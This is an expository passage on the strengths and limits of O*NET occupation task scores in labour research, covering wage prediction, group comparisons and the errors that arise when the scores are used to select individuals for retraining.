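Researchers have sound reasons to keep using occupation scores. O*NET is public, so anyone can check a result or repeat it with a different formula. It also covers nearly the whole labour market, and researchers can link it to millions of census records, whereas surveys of individual tasks are small and rare. Researchers can compare results over many years if they allow for changes in O*NET's questions and raters.

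The scores also predict average outcomes reasonably well. In Autor and Handel's data, three O*NET scores explained 25 percent of the variation in hourly wages, while workers' own answers explained 30 percent. O*NET's abstract score still predicted pay after Autor and Handel accounted for education and the tasks that individuals reported, but its routine score did not. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that routine work in automating industries was strongly related to falling wages.

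This supports using the scores to find occupations that deserve closer study, estimate how a region's mix of jobs might expose it to a technology, or compare the occupations that large groups hold. Averaging over thousands of people cancels out individual differences unrelated to the group, but not a difference that runs through the whole group, such as employers giving women more of the routine work in the same job. The scores therefore cannot show that two groups do the same work or are treated equally within an occupation. They also cannot show that a job has stayed the same since O*NET last surveyed it.

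Using the scores to choose individuals for retraining is even harder to justify. Suppose a programme offers places to everyone whose occupation is in the top half for routine work. With a correlation of 0.33 and bell-shaped distributions, about 61 percent of them would be in the top half by their own account of their work, compared with 50 percent if the programme chose people at random. Some of the errors would come from workers' imprecise answers, but many people would still get or lose a place because of tasks that others in their occupation do. Caseworkers could avoid some of these mistakes by asking applicants what they did in their last job.
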